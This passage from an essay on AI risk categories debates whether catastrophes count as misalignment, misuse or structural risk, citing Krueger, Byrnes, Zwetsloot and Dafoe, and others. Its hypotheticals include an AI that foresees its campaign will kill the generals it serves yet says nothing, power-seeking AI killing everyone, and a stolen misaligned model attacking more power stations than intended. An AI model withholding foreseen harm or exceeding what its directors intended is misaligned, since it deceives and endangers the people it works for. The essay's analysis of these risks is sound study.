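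A critic could build on Krueger's remark by arguing that an AI that knew its campaign would kill the generals and said nothing wasn't trying to do what they wanted, since they presumably wanted to survive. On this view, the example refutes claim (a) only if the systems couldn't foresee the combined result, or if they warned the generals and the generals' decision to take the risk didn't count as misuse. Byrnes considered such wars an edge case, and thought most scenarios in which power-seeking AI kills everyone clearly involve behaviour nobody intended.

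A critic can avoid the charge of triviality by describing in advance an AI catastrophe that would *not* count as misalignment. A critic who can't do so is only reporting how they use the word. The same test applies to structural risk. If structure is a way of looking at any risk, the claim that most AI risk is structural could also be trivial. Krueger's version has content only if changing the incentives would prevent a large part of the danger.

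### Categories that overlap

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who introduced the idea of structural risk, didn't assume that a catastrophe must belong in one category, though that assumption is common in the dispute. They wanted analysts to study how AI and its often competitive environment shape each other, in addition to studying accidents and misuse. Later work has mostly kept the overlap between categories. For example, the four risk areas in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper can apply to the same event. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) concentrates on the dynamics of structural risk as industries adopt AI.

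Overlapping categories are useful because a single chain of events can fall under all of them. For example, a company in a race might spend less on information security, and someone might then steal one of its models and tell it to attack a power station. If the model is also misaligned, it might attack more stations than the thief wanted. An accurate report on the attack would list the race, the weak security, the theft and the model's goals as causes.

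Clarke and Whittlestone also list risks in which AI changes the structure and something else does the harm. For example, AI might make it easier to coordinate work inside a large company, which would give large companies an advantage over small ones and make markets more monopolistic. The AI works properly and nobody means any harm, so neither half of the objection applies. But a more monopolistic market isn't a catastrophe, and a defender of structural risk would still have to show how it leads to one without misalignment or misuse.
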